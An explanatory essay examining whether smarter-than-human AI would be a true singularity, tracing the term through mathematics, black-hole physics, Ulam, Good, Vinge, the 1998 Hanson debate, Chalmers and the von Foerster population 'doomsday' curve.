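# Would smarter-than-human AI be a true singularity if the laws of physics stayed the same?

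## What "singularity" means in mathematics, in physics and in talk about AI

The technological singularity is a proposed turning point in history, which most writers tie to the creation of minds smarter than humans. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it has the more extreme meaning of a point at which a quantity grows without limit or a theory no longer yields results. People who use the word for AI disagree about how much of that older meaning applies.

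Two imaginary inventions show how people disagree about the word "singularity". The first is a machine that outdoes the best humans in practically every intellectual field, yet runs on ordinary electricity and obeys every law in the physics textbooks. The second is a machine that can visit any past date. It makes nobody smarter, but it breaks what looks like a basic rule of the world, that causes come before their effects. Many writers on AI would readily call the first machine a singularity. Others think that a new kind of thinker in an unchanged universe is just a very big event, and would reserve the word for something more like the time machine.

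### The mathematical sense

The function 1/x grows without limit as a positive x shrinks towards zero. Its value is 10 at x = 0.1, 100 at x = 0.01 and a million at x = one millionth. At zero it has no value, because no number multiplied by zero gives 1. Mathematicians call x = 0 a singularity of this function. They also use the word for milder cases, such as a sharp corner where a curve has no definite slope, but unlimited growth is the kind that matters for arguments about technology.

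Fast growth alone does not produce a singularity. A quantity that doubles every two years still has a finite value on every future date, so an exponential curve contains no singularity. For one to occur on a particular date, the time between doublings has to keep shrinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, described such a case in the 1990s, and the economist Robin Hanson quoted it in an email debate (selected posts in Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). In his example, computers as able as human engineers take over designing faster computers, and they need two years to double their own speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and so on.

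The waiting times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, and this endless sum comes to exactly 4. If P is computing speed as a multiple of its starting value and t is the number of years since the start, the doublings all lie on the curve

P = 4 / (4 − t)

which gives 1 at the start, 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. This is 1/x again, with the trouble spot moved to year four.

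Yudkowsky's scenario is the only actual mathematical singularity in the debate's selected posts, and he did not mean year four as a forecast. He replied in the same exchange that the scenario "does not describe a plausible situation", partly because nothing justifies assuming that the doublings go on forever, and that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback. Hanson made the more empirical objection that the human population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match.

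When a formula gives an infinite value, the real quantity is often finite. A standard approximation for the pressure on a thin wing multiplies the low-speed value by 1/√(1 − M²), where M is the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. At M = 1 the approximation gives an infinite pressure. Aircraft have flown through M = 1 since 1947, and the pressure on their wings stays finite. The approximation fails there because it leaves out effects that become important near the speed of sound. A mathematical singularity in a model of technological progress could easily be a similar failure of the model.

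### The gravitational sense

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, describes gravity as the curving of spacetime, which is space and time taken together. It predicts that a heavy enough star can collapse into a black hole. Popular writing about AI tends to confuse two parts of a black hole that physicists distinguish.

The event horizon is the boundary of a black hole. No signal from inside, not even light, can reach an observer outside. The singularity lies at the centre, where spacetime as general relativity describes it comes to an end. An article from the Long Now Foundation, an organisation that promotes long-term thinking, distinguishes the horizon from the singularity and quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that at the singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down".

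Known physics works very well at a black hole's horizon. A black hole stretches anything that falls towards it, because gravity pulls harder on the near end than on the far end. The stretching per metre of the object's length is 2GM/r³, where M is the black hole's mass, r is the distance from its centre and G is the gravitational constant. The horizon of a black hole that does not spin is at r = 2GM/c², where c is the speed of light. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, that is about three kilometres. At the horizon, the stretching is c⁶/(4G²M²), which is finite and smaller for heavier black holes. A traveller could cross the horizon of a sufficiently massive black hole without feeling anything unusual, and general relativity predicts what happens on both sides.

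If r goes to zero instead, the same formula grows without limit, as 1/x did, and general relativity no longer predicts what happens next. Many physicists suspect that the theory stops being valid there, and that a quantum theory of gravity would replace the infinity with something else. The equations also allow singularities with no horizon around them, so being a singularity and being hidden from view are separate properties.

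The difference between an event horizon and a singularity matters when the terms are applied to AI. An event horizon limits what a particular observer can find out, but the laws of nature still hold on the far side. The claim that humans cannot foresee what much smarter minds will do describes a similar limit. At a gravitational singularity, the laws of physics as currently known break down. Someone who hears "singularity" and expects broken physics is therefore thinking of the centre of a black hole, while someone who expects only an obscured view is, strictly speaking, thinking of the event horizon.

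### How the word reached technology

The use of "singularity" in talk about AI traces back to an obituary in a mathematical journal, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, in which Ulam (1958) remembered his friend, one of the founders of modern computing. In a passage on von Neumann's worry that interest in abstract science might fade, Ulam mentioned a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not go on.

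Later writers have put a good deal of weight on this sentence, but Ulam is reporting the subject of a conversation, not quoting von Neumann, so the word "singularity" could be either man's. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Both mathematicians would have known the term, though Ulam doesn't indicate whether he meant the allusion. The passage describes technological progress in general bringing the familiar form of human life to an end. It mentions neither black holes (the name came into general use only in the late 1960s) nor machines smarter than people.

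The idea of the smarter machine came from the British statistician I. J. Good. According to his own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, he first presented it in talks in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished an amended draft in May 1964. The printed version is Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which many later authors date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention humans needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.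 Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended.

Good's argument assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier to find by at least as much as the remaining improvements get harder. The definition does not guarantee this. If the assumption holds, the machines will far surpass their makers, but the argument still contains no infinity. Explosions stop, usually when the fuel runs out. Good's reasoning is about who does the inventing and how quickly, and ordinary physics allows everything it describes.

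Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a scientific panel in 1982. He wrote a piece of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, and he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in his list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

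Vinge introduced the black hole comparison in the *Omni* piece, writing that once humans create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach "a kind of singularity", a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He chose the right part of the black hole, but he used it to illustrate impenetrability, and he was predicting a failure of human understanding. According to the passage in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he believed that the prospect already troubled some of his fellow science-fiction writers, who could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, a writer now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

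Ten years later, Vinge presented the essay that made the idea famous at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge (1993) predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because people would have to discard their "old models" and deal with a different reality. He quoted both Ulam's sentence and Good's argument, but differed from von Neumann in considering the arrival of superhuman minds, rather than technical progress alone, the essence of the singularity.

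The symposium text of Vinge's 1993 essay mentions neither a black hole nor an event horizon, although people often report that it compares the future to a black hole. Its images are the discarded models, an "opaque wall across the future" that science-fiction writers had begun to feel, and a shock wave in a fast-moving gas, which Vinge used to describe how the event draws nearer as progress speeds up. ArtsJournal's press digest *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* wrongly credits the essay with a comparison to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole". The digest also gets the physics wrong, since the edge of a black hole is its horizon.

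When Vinge wrote in the essay that the change would be "a throwing away of all the previous rules", he probably meant the rules people use to anticipate events rather than the laws of physics. The sentence begins "From the human point of view", and the paragraphs around it are about the speed of invention and the loss of control.

### The discussion of September 1998

By the late 1990s the idea had a following. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) explains that conversations about it rarely stayed on one topic long enough for anybody to examine it critically. So Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version in particular. His mailing-list announcement, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998), limited each comment to 1,500 words. Vinge would reply to them all, and two weeks of open debate would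 follow on the Extropians list, an email forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits.

Thirteen of the 34 invitees sent comments. Gregory Benford and David Brin were science-fiction authors with training in physics. Nick Bostrom and Max More came from philosophy, Michael Nielsen from quantum theory, and Damien Broderick had just published a book on the subject. The others were Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Freeman Dyson were also invited but sent no comment. The group was mostly sympathetic, which makes its disagreement over the basic concept more telling than the same disagreement among outsiders. A scholarly anthology, *The Transhumanist Reader*, later reprinted the exchange as *A Critical Discussion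 of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

Vinge opened his replies by reducing his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and once it exists, progress will take forms qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. Neither claim is about infinity or the laws of physics. When commenters raised infinity, Vinge said he did not mean that anything becomes infinite. He had taken the word as a metaphor from general relativity, which had presumably taken it from mathematics, to describe a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to take over. In his answer to McCluskey, he conceded that the false suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness, and said he liked "the transcendence" as an alternative, apart from its religious overtones.

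Some people on the list would have preferred "horizon", in the ordinary sense of something that recedes as you walk towards it. In one of the posts that Finney and colleagues collected, Vinge agreed that a person who grew into a superhuman mind would see a horizon and never a wall. He still kept the word "singularity", because flexible human minds could get used to what lay beyond past technical horizons, whereas he expected this change to be more like the gap between a chimpanzee and a human. The horizon comparison also assumes that the traveller remains the same person throughout, which Vinge doubted. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, where it seems odd to say that the embryo has merely moved on to better things.

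Hanson had hoped to keep the debate in order by asking only about Vinge's concept. He did this "exactly to avoid this elephant that becomes all things to all people", he wrote in a passage that survives in a list message titled *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*. Ten days into the open debate, he gave up. He concluded in the collected posts that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept. Hanson was complaining, but his summary also fairly describes a modest, usable definition that requires no change in the laws of physics. The main positions disagree about whether such a modest definition deserves so grand a word.

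On the capability view, creating superhuman intelligence is enough for a singularity, so the laboratory's machine qualifies whether or not the laws of physics change. On the physics view, only an infinity or a break in fundamental physical rules counts as a singularity, so the time machine is the better candidate. On the effects view, a singularity has happened only when the world at large has been transformed, so neither machine counts while it sits unused.

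## The case that superhuman intelligence is enough

People who hold the capability view usually also predict that the world will change very quickly once superhuman intelligence exists. But their definition of a singularity requires only that such intelligence exist, so a singularity would still have happened even if all those predictions were wrong.

### What Vinge's two claims leave open

In 1998 Vinge reduced his idea to two claims. One, that superhuman intelligence is within reach, is a forecast. If it is wrong, there will be no singularity, but the concept will be as clear as before. The other, that such minds would make progress harder to understand, is a conditional, which could be true even if nobody ever builds such a mind. Vinge sometimes said that the later world would be unknowable, but this claim requires only that people understand new advances less well, in some qualitative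 way, than they understood the old ones.

In one of the selected posts by Finney and colleagues from the open debate, Vinge wrote that his two claims leave the form of the post-human world "not at all specified or restricted". He allowed for a hard takeoff, in which superhuman minds outpace everyone almost at once, and a soft one, slow enough for people to adjust. He also allowed for several routes, including AI, biology, closer links between people and computers, and networks that develop minds of their own. He ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. He put no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. He ranked Metaman lower, a version he called very "gentle", in which humanity and its machines grow together into one planet-wide organism. Since his concept of the singularity covers both Metaman and a hard takeoff, speed can't be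 part of its definition.

The definition of a singularity doesn't include new physics. Gregory Benford commented that anyone who passed through a singularity would still have to obey the laws of the universe and would not, for instance, fly faster than light. Vinge replied that he disagreed only with Benford's last sentence, which was about whether the new minds would still depend on ordinary humans for physical power. He told Damien Sullivan that he did not expect superhumans to discover the first cause of the universe or compute effectively with infinite numbers. Such feats seemed to him to belong to "a different category of progress", though he no longer thought them starkly impossible.

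Some careful readers put Vinge's threshold elsewhere. The quantum theorist Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, read the 1993 essay as describing three events in a row. Computers reach human intelligence (A), they rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they far exceed it (B), and this transforms the world beyond recognition (C). Nielsen identified the singularity with C, so its probability is

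p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

He thought that a reasonable person could put each of the first two factors anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and the third from 0.2 to 0.9. Multiplying the three gives a range of 0.2 to about 73 percent. Anyone who thinks that the machines themselves are the singularity can drop the last factor, and the range becomes 1 to 81 percent. This change of definition alone raises the lowest estimate fivefold.

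The 1993 essay partly supports more than one reading. Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the singularity, but a few pages later he said the same of the "intellectual runaway" of machines building smarter machines. The first can happen without the second, since a laboratory might build one superhuman machine that never manages to design a better one. The 1998 claims refer only to the existence of superhuman intelligence, so by then Vinge had left the runaway out of the definition, although he still expected it.

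### Why technical riches would not qualify

Vinge thought a singularity was more than a very large amount of progress. It mattered a great deal to him whether the progress came from smarter minds or from better tools in the hands of ordinary ones. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He took this picture from the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, whose 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* predicted a comfortable end to progress. In Vinge's version, nothing ever "wakes up". Computer hardware becomes very powerful and then stops improving, because humans can't automate the design work that further improvement requires. Stent himself had written that the development of intelligence beyond the human level would be enough to break his projections.

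In 1998 Vinge gave this scenario a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" (Moore's law being the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip). It states that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each doubling of the hardware adds the same fixed amount to what the software can do. Raising computing power from one unit to a thousand takes about ten doublings and adds about ten steps of improvement. Going from a thousand to a million takes an enormous further investment and adds only about ten more. Vinge said he was not claiming the law was true, and that without a measure of software effectiveness his statement of it was "a bungle". It still usefully describes his fear that tools would keep getting stronger while their users lost the ability to coordinate them.

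In his comment for the 1998 discussion, Nick Bostrom came close to a controlled comparison of two technologies, superintelligence and nanotechnology. He used "nanotechnology" to mean mature molecular manufacturing, including a device that could assemble nearly anything. He expected either technology to lead to the other fairly soon, but asked what would happen if only one existed.

Bostrom expected nanotechnology alone to bring very fast progress by the standards of the time, but no singularity. Human engineers would still face a huge task in designing complicated machines and medical instruments, and it would presumably take several years before molecular factories made most things. But he thought there might still be a singularity with superintelligence alone. Important features of the world could change radically in a very short time, especially if thoughts and experiences count among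 them, though nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer within days.

The comparison is a good test because nanotechnology would give people about as much control over matter as ordinary physics allows. If the size of the physical change decided what counts as a singularity, nanotechnology should qualify more easily than a disembodied mind. Vinge agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology wouldn't qualify, and was more pessimistic. He thought our tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off.

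However, the comparison supports the capability view less clearly than it seems to. Bostrom wrote only that a singularity "might" follow from superintelligence alone, and both parts of his reasoning are about how quickly the world would change. Someone who thinks the singularity is the transformation itself, and that superintelligence is its most reliable cause, could accept everything he said. Vinge's reason is more fundamental, because it concerns what human designers can do, but it depends on his conjecture that they would reach a limit.

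### Chalmers's three senses

Philosophers mostly ignored the subject until David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to make the argument rigorous. He found people using the word in three senses. In the loose sense, a singularity is any process in which ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. The moderate sense, which he thought was perhaps the core one, is Good's intelligence explosion. It doesn't require the machines' speed to explode too, or anything to become infinite.

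Chalmers spent little time defending this choice, but the rest of the article shows why he preferred it. The loose sense doesn't require smarter minds, so a series of unsettling inventions by ordinary engineers could qualify. The strict sense requires something that, as he noted, the accepted laws of physics appear to rule out. The moderate sense describes the part of the singularity scenario that has an argument behind it.

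Chalmers built the argument on three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His premises are that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ soon after AI+, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision to stop prevents machines from using their abilities.

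Chalmers also distinguished intelligence from speed. As he uses the terms, speeding up a mind without any other relevant change does not make it more intelligent. In one of his examples, each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. If this continued forever, infinitely many generations would fit into four years, as in Yudkowsky's scenario. The explosion would still be considerable if the process stopped after ten successors. The last machine would be 1,024 times as fast as the first and about 2.6 times as intelligent (on whatever scale makes "10 percent" meaningful), and it would arrive less than two days before the four-year mark.

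How far the intelligence explosion goes depends on how large each improvement is. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can go on forever and still approach a limit, as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never gets past 2. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers pointed out that his argument rules this out by definition, because it requires each generation to exceed the last by at least some fixed amount, so *n* generations bring at least *n* times that amount. This answers the mathematical objection, but McDermott can still dispute the factual claim that machines will keep finding improvements of that size.

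Chalmers's definition is therefore stricter than Vinge's. In the reply, he wrote that stories about greater-than-human intelligence alone deal with "an important topic that falls short of a full singularity". A machine that outdoes every human but never improves on itself would meet Vinge's 1998 definition but not Chalmers's. The laboratory's machine would meet both if it started an explosion, since neither definition requires it to break a law of nature.

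### A new source of progress

These definitions rest on an argument about where progress comes from. Human minds developed every earlier technology, including disruptive ones like electricity. Printing and computers gave those minds better tools, but a scientist in 1990 had roughly the same brain as a scribe in Babylon. An invention that replaces the inventors changes the process that produces inventions, so it differs in kind from earlier technologies.

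A rough formula shows what changes. Let K be the stock of knowledge, N the number of people adding to it and m the ability of each of them. Then

growth of K = N × m × g(K)

where g(K) stands for how much existing knowledge helps or hinders the search for more. Over recorded history N and K have grown enormously and m has hardly moved. Superhuman AI would make m grow, and because knowledge of how to build minds is part of K, the growth of m would itself depend on what earlier minds had discovered. Yudkowsky made this point in another of the selected posts by Finney and colleagues, when he wrote that once technology can enhance intelligence, people are no longer dealing with the *human* progress curve.

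Vinge's evolutionary analogy has the same structure. Vinge wrote in 1993 that animals can often adapt no faster than natural selection works, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Human thought broke no law of physics, but most people would probably agree that this faster way of solving problems was a turning point in the history of life rather than one more adaptation.

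But the formula gives too much weight to large numbers of minds. Because it multiplies N by m, enough weak minds could always make up for one strong mind. Vinge doubted this, suggesting that a dog's mind, sped up enormously, might not produce a single human insight even after a thousand years of thought. He called a mind that is merely faster than a human "weakly superhuman", and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs from a human's as a human's differs from a dog's. He was willing to count the weak kind as superhumanity too. In the 1998 debate he said that sped-up copies of human brains would not become much greater within themselves, but that to the outside world "a form of superhumanity would exist". The argument from a new source of progress is much more convincing for strong superhumanity, because a faster human is still recognisably the old source.

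Its premise about the past is also open to challenge. Sullivan objected on the list to the phrase "constant, unenhanced minds", because engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next and probably couldn't have built current chips otherwise. He also said that companies were already superintelligences, since a company can build a Boeing 747 even though no single person fully understands one. Vinge reported that when he spoke at an AI conference in 1982, an audience member thought the Metaman version of the singularity had happened centuries ago.

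If an organisation counts as a superhuman mind, the event that the capability view places in the future has already happened. Defenders of the view therefore need a reason to exclude companies such as Boeing. The most natural one is that a company's ideas still come from human heads, which exchange them slowly through speech and documents. A company changes how N people combine their efforts but doesn't change m, whereas I. J. Good's machine would do the thinking itself. This seems a fair line to draw, although tightly connected teams of humans and computers would blur it.

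### The same curve with earlier dates

The Foresight Institute, founded to promote nanotechnology, published *Singularity, part 5*, an essay that accepts the prospect of self-improving AI but denies that it would be anything new in kind. The essay distinguishes two things that people confuse when they talk about intelligence. One is what IQ tests measure, which stays fairly stable over a person's life. The other is the growing knowledge and sophistication of the scientific community. Scientists don't get much cleverer from one generation to the next, but science constantly improves itself because its discoveries lead to better instruments and better ways of communicating. The author expects AI to improve itself in this second way.

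The essay then turns to von Neumann's complexity barrier, the critical level of complexity above which machines can build ever more capable machines instead of worse and worse copies. If the human scientific community is already above this barrier, a self-improving AI will be another such community running faster. A robot whose brain consisted of 100,000 excellent human-equivalent minds, each a hundred times as fast as a biological one, would do ten million person-years of thinking every year. The essay is willing to call this robot "hyperhuman", but argues that it would understand nothing that the same people could not have understood in principle, given enough centuries. On a graph of the growth of knowledge, adding AI to a purely human future would give "exactly the same line" with different dates along the bottom.

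According to the essay, anyone who disagrees would have to believe that a computer program originally written by humans could have a form of intelligence that no arrangement of intelligent humans could simulate, however fast they worked. No such intelligence exists, because people with pencils can carry out any computation that a computer can.

This challenge is clever, but it tests the wrong ability. People can follow a program's steps without understanding what it does or being able to invent it. The challenge also allows people "enough centuries" to finish, which could be a very long time. If a computer performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and all eight billion people on Earth do one operation a second each, without sleep or mistakes, they would need about 35 hours to reproduce one second of the machine's work and about 125,000 years to reproduce one year.

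Chalmers answered a similar argument from the logician Selmer Bringsjord, who held that ordinary computers could never create machines of a higher computational class, and therefore could never reach superintelligence. Chalmers replied that computational class doesn't determine how intelligent something is. If human minds belong to the same class as ordinary computers, then so do those of mice, apes and Einstein, and nobody has shown that Einstein was near the top of that class. It has room for a mind as far above humans as humans are above mice. The essay's observation that AI would consist entirely of human ideas, in direct line of descent, doesn't rule out such a mind either, because humans descend in an unbroken line from animals that could not do arithmetic.

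The picture of a single line also assumes that humans alone would eventually reach the same places. Vinge thought that human progress would level off, so the two curves would differ in more than their dates. Hanson rejected this in his 1998 comment because groups of people already manage systems that no individual could understand. His argument is stronger, since Vinge offered little more than a hunch about software. But the assumption looks doubtful even if human progress has no ceiling. When Hanson later suggested that rising IQ scores and cultural development would produce superintelligence anyway, Chalmers answered that IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years. That might take people as far as AI+, but nowhere near as far beyond present humans as humans are beyond mice.

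Apart from I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, the best reply to the essay is that AI would speed up thinking far more than it speeds up everything else that knowledge depends on. A mathematician who thinks a hundred times faster may prove theorems nearly a hundred times faster, but a drug trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years, and light from a distant star arrives no sooner. Discoveries that require mostly thought would come decades or centuries early, and those that require slow experiments would come only a little early. This would change the order of discoveries and the knowledge available when each was made, and so change what people and machines looked for next. The course of discovery would differ even if AI were not a new type of mind and humans could have made every discovery by themselves.

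The essay nearly grants this. It makes one exception, for a future in which people understand how to build a mechanical system with common sense, because that knowledge might revolutionise companies and governments even if nobody built robots. A society that had reformed its institutions this way would presumably make different discoveries from one that had not.

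## The case that a true singularity needs an infinity or a break in physical law

The Foresight Institute's essay and its critics disagree about how different a self-improving AI would be, but neither side expects it to break a law of physics. On the physics view, that is enough reason not to call it a singularity. Nobody seems to have defended this view at length, so the case for it draws on several writers, some of whom expected superhuman AI and were arguing about something else.

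### The literal reading

Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten argued in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, that a literal singularity would require the doubling time of machine intelligence to shrink to zero. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect that, and concluded that the AI "Singularity" could hardly be a true mathematical one.

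Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, objected that the event wouldn't even be a point. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had described the singularity as a period, and Szabo asked why anyone who meant a period would still use a word for a single point.

The failure of a model is not enough to make a singularity, because models of society fail all the time and nobody calls each failure one. Vinge did use the word for a place where a simple model fails, not for an infinity, and physicists use it in a similar way. But the failure of general relativity at the centre of a black hole is much deeper, because no established theory can replace it there. If superhuman AI made every economic forecast worthless, physicists could still calculate how much heat its chips gave off and how long its signals took to cross the Atlantic.

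Peter McCluskey, one of the commenters in 1998, accepted the literal meaning of "singularity" but concluded that the event should be renamed. He expected progress to follow an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the end, and thought the word's mathematical associations encouraged people to imagine a vertical jump. So a person can agree with the physics view about what the word means and still expect everything that Vinge expected.

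### What growth to infinity requires

An exponential curve never reaches infinity, and Felten added that faster growth doesn't necessarily get there either. The deciding factor is how long all the doublings take together, as three made-up quantities show:

| Time taken by each successive doubling, in years | Growth after 20 years | Infinite on a definite date? |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | about a thousandfold | No |
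| 2, 1, ⅔, ½, … | a factor with more than 3,700 digits | No |
| 2, 1, ½, ¼, … | no value | Yes, after 4 years |

In the middle row, the nth doubling takes 2/n years. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the quantity is finite on every date. The bottom row shows hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Yudkowsky's illustration of computers that design faster computers follows this pattern.

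Robin Hanson's comment in the 1998 discussion explains what would have to be true of intelligence for it to grow this way. He described an engineer whose task is to make itself 1 percent smarter. If the task stays equally hard as the engineer improves, an engineer that is twice as smart finishes it in half the time. Writing I for intelligence, t for time and a for a constant, this means that

dI/dt = a × I²

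and the solution of this equation is a hyperbola, which becomes infinite after a finite time. If the next 1 percent instead becomes twice as hard whenever intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel and growth is merely exponential. If it becomes harder still, growth is slower than exponential.

Hanson thought that improvements would get harder, because people make the easiest ones first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Better computers had made engineers much "smarter" over the decades, but Moore's law had not accelerated, because their design problems had become harder too. In Finney and colleagues' selection of posts, Damien Sullivan similarly said he saw no reason why chips that help to design better chips should produce explosive rather than exponential growth.

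Yudkowsky did not think his scenario was plausible either. He called it a "least-case argument" because it showed that progress would be far faster than the human pace even if nothing changed except speed. He actually expected improvements in the quality of thought and several sharp spikes from other technologies as well, none of which needed an infinite series.

Known physics would interrupt the series fairly early. The 62nd doubling would have to be finished in about 27 trillionths of a second, less time than light needs to cross a chip one centimetre wide, so no signal could cross the chip before the next design was due. By then, however, the computers would already be about two billion billion times as fast as at the start, which is finite but would probably not reassure most people.

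### The population that was due to become infinite

Hyperbolic growth is not just a thought experiment. With 24 estimates of the world's population over about two thousand years, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve that reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist, and the other two were his students. Their formula was

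N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population doubles roughly whenever the remaining time halves. Starting in 1960, the successive doublings take about 34, 17, 8 and 4 years.

Von Foerster and colleagues suggested a mechanism for the formula. In most species, crowding eventually slows reproduction because the animals compete for food. But if members of a species can communicate, a larger population might cooperate better and so overcome the dangers and shortages that hold other populations back. The growth rate would then rise with the population, making the yearly increase roughly proportional to N². This is the equation for Hanson's self-improving engineer, with population in place of intelligence.

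During the 1970s and 1980s, the curve was closer to the actual population than many demographers' projections were, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). The article says growth fell behind the curve in about 1993. In the abstract of a talk, the mathematician Brad Willms found the population still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date (Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*). The two sources differ slightly, but both put the crossing in the mid-1990s.

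After that the gap became enormous. For the start of 2025, nearly two years before the formula reaches infinity, it gives about 96 billion people, almost twelve times the real number. The real population is about 8.2 billion, and the United Nations expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to a post reproduced in a Greek newspaper article, Ta Nea's *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026). One hour before reaching infinity, the formula gives about 1.4 million billion people, or roughly ten on every square metre of land.

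Von Foerster told Time magazine in 1960 that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death", but the magazine added that he did not really believe the human race would breed itself to infinity. The date was a warning about what would happen if growth continued as before. Growth has since slowed, and the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

The uneventful passing of 13 November 2026 is little direct evidence about AI, but it shows that a curve can fit two thousand years of human history, have a plausible mechanism behind it, and still end in an infinity that is only an artefact of the formula. A good fit can't establish an infinity, because all the data come from the part of the curve where a quantity that will diverge looks the same as one that will level off. Anyone who fits a hyperbola to computing power or to AI's abilities has the same problem.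 The episode also counts against Vinge's looser meaning, since a smooth and simple model did fail in the 1990s and hardly anybody noticed.

Growth did accelerate before the failure, however. Felten had written that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied under CITP's post that population growth had risen from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 percent. Almost every measure of human output showed a similar pattern over the long run. Christiano agreed that growth rates couldn't rise forever. He thought the interesting question was whether the economy had room to grow by 10 or even 100 percent a year, and he expected that most people would count a very large increase as a singularity. An economy growing at a steady 100 percent a year would double annually, which is extraordinary by historical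 standards, but its growth would still be exponential.

AI might also restart the loop that von Foerster described, in which more people produced more inventions and more inventions fed more people, until richer societies began to have fewer children. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, blamed this slowdown for "cancelling" the singularity that the old trend pointed to, and suggested that AI could revive the trend by turning money into researchers. A company that earned more could then buy more research immediately, instead of waiting for the population to grow. This is a good reason to expect faster growth, but not infinite growth, because the new researchers would need chips and electricity.

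### Benford's resistive term

Gregory Benford made a general argument against infinities of this kind in the comment that opens the 1998 collection. He wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", meaning that nothing works perfectly, and that glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any group that tried to race ahead of everyone else.

The mathematical half of his claim is easy to check on the population equation. If resistance grows as the cube of the population, the equation becomes

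dN/dt = a × N² × (1 − N/K)

where K is the size at which resistance balances growth. When N is a hundredth of K, growth is still 99 percent of what it was without the resistance, and an observer with imperfect data would see a hyperbola heading for infinity. At half of K growth has fallen by half, and at K it stops. The blog post *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* makes a correction of this sort, named after the Belgian mathematician who first described populations that level off. Its interactive model no longer has a setting for the doomsday date, because the corrected curve doesn't have one.

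Benford's word "simple" needs a qualification. A resistance that grows only in proportion to N, such as a constant death rate, does not prevent the infinity if the population starts large enough, because N² exceeds any fixed multiple of N once N is large enough. The resistance has to grow faster than the process it opposes. Physical limits behave this way, because a process that needed infinite energy or space would run out.

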